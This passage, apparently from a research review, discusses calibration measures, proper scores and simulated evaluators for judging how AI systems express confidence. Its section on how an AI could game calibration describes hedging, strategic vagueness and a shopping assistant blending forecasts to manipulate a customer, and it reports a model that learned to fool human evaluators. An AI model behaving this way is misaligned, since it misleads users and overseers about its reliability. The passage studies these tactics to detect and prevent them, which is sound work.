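An evaluator who hides what she knows can lower her calibration error without changing her result on the new measure, but her Brier score gets worse. Researchers should therefore pay evaluators according to a proper score, such as the Brier score. If they have only a set of reports, they can detect this behavior with AUROC, which falls to 0.5.

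Evaluators have more ways to cheat if they learn whether each answer was right before they judge the next. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) notes that people can lower their calibration error by basing predictions on past results. Suppose an evaluator has said "70%" about ten answers and only five were right. She can then say "70%" about seven answers she is certain are right, which brings the total to 12 right out of 17, or 71%. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes a similar incentive to make up for earlier mistakes.

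*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that any calibration measure that meets even a very weak standard for distinguishing calibrated from miscalibrated reports will sometimes reward a false report of confidence, even when the outcomes are independent. The simplest ways to address this are to withhold feedback until the end or, if feedback is important, to pay people according to a proper score for each answer.

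### How an AI could game it

An AI trained only to reduce false confidence could learn to hedge everything, though a proper score would reveal this. Band and colleagues avoided the problem by training their model on readers' logarithmic scores instead of on calibration alone. The model expressed a wide range of confidence levels instead of always stating its average accuracy.

Vagueness is harder to detect. Band and colleagues attributed part of an early version's high accuracy on biographies to claims that were true but less precise. Saying that someone "contributed to the automotive industry" is less likely to be wrong than naming the teams he worked for. To expose vagueness, researchers should ask readers specific questions chosen before the AI writes its answer.

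An AI could also manipulate people while keeping them perfectly calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an adviser who must stay calibrated can still gain by blending accurate forecasts into vaguer ones. Suppose a shopping assistant knows that 50 products each have a 90% chance of suiting a customer, and 50 others each have a 30% chance. The customer buys anything with at least a 60% chance. If the assistant tells her the actual chances, she buys only the first 50. If it says "60%" about every product, she buys all 100, and 60 of them suit her, so she is perfectly calibrated. The problem would show up in her AUROC, which falls from 0.81 to 0.5.

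### Can simulated evaluators replace people?

Developers could save a lot of money by using a language model to simulate the evaluator. Band and colleagues trained their model with a simulated reader, and in tests, simulated and human readers gave closely matching results. But the researchers told their readers to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text. If a text contains "I am 75% confident", a reader mainly has to find the number. Simulating that is much easier than simulating a person who trusts an answer because it sounds knowledgeable.

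A simulated evaluator's agreement with people on ordinary outputs doesn't establish that it can replace them in training. In Wen and colleagues' study, the results of two easy tests matched evaluators' judgments of programs almost as well as the evaluators' judgments matched each other, yet the model trained to pass those tests also learned to fool people. An AI trained to reduce a simulated evaluator's false confidence might similarly learn to do so without reducing that of real users.

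A simulated evaluator may also answer from memory instead of being persuaded by the arguments. Michael and colleagues warn that an AI judge may have seen their stories in its training data. Carro and colleagues found that people corrected their judgements through debate but weaker AI models did not, so simulations can also give the wrong answer about which kinds of help work. Even for the simple task of identifying which film answers amounted to "I don't know", Marcoccia and colleagues found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 too unreliable and relied on human coders.

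Simulated evaluators are still a cheap way to compare many early versions of a model. Developers could then test the most promising versions on people, using questions and evaluators not used in training. If the human results rank those versions differently from the simulation, developers should trust the human results and correct the simulation before using it again.
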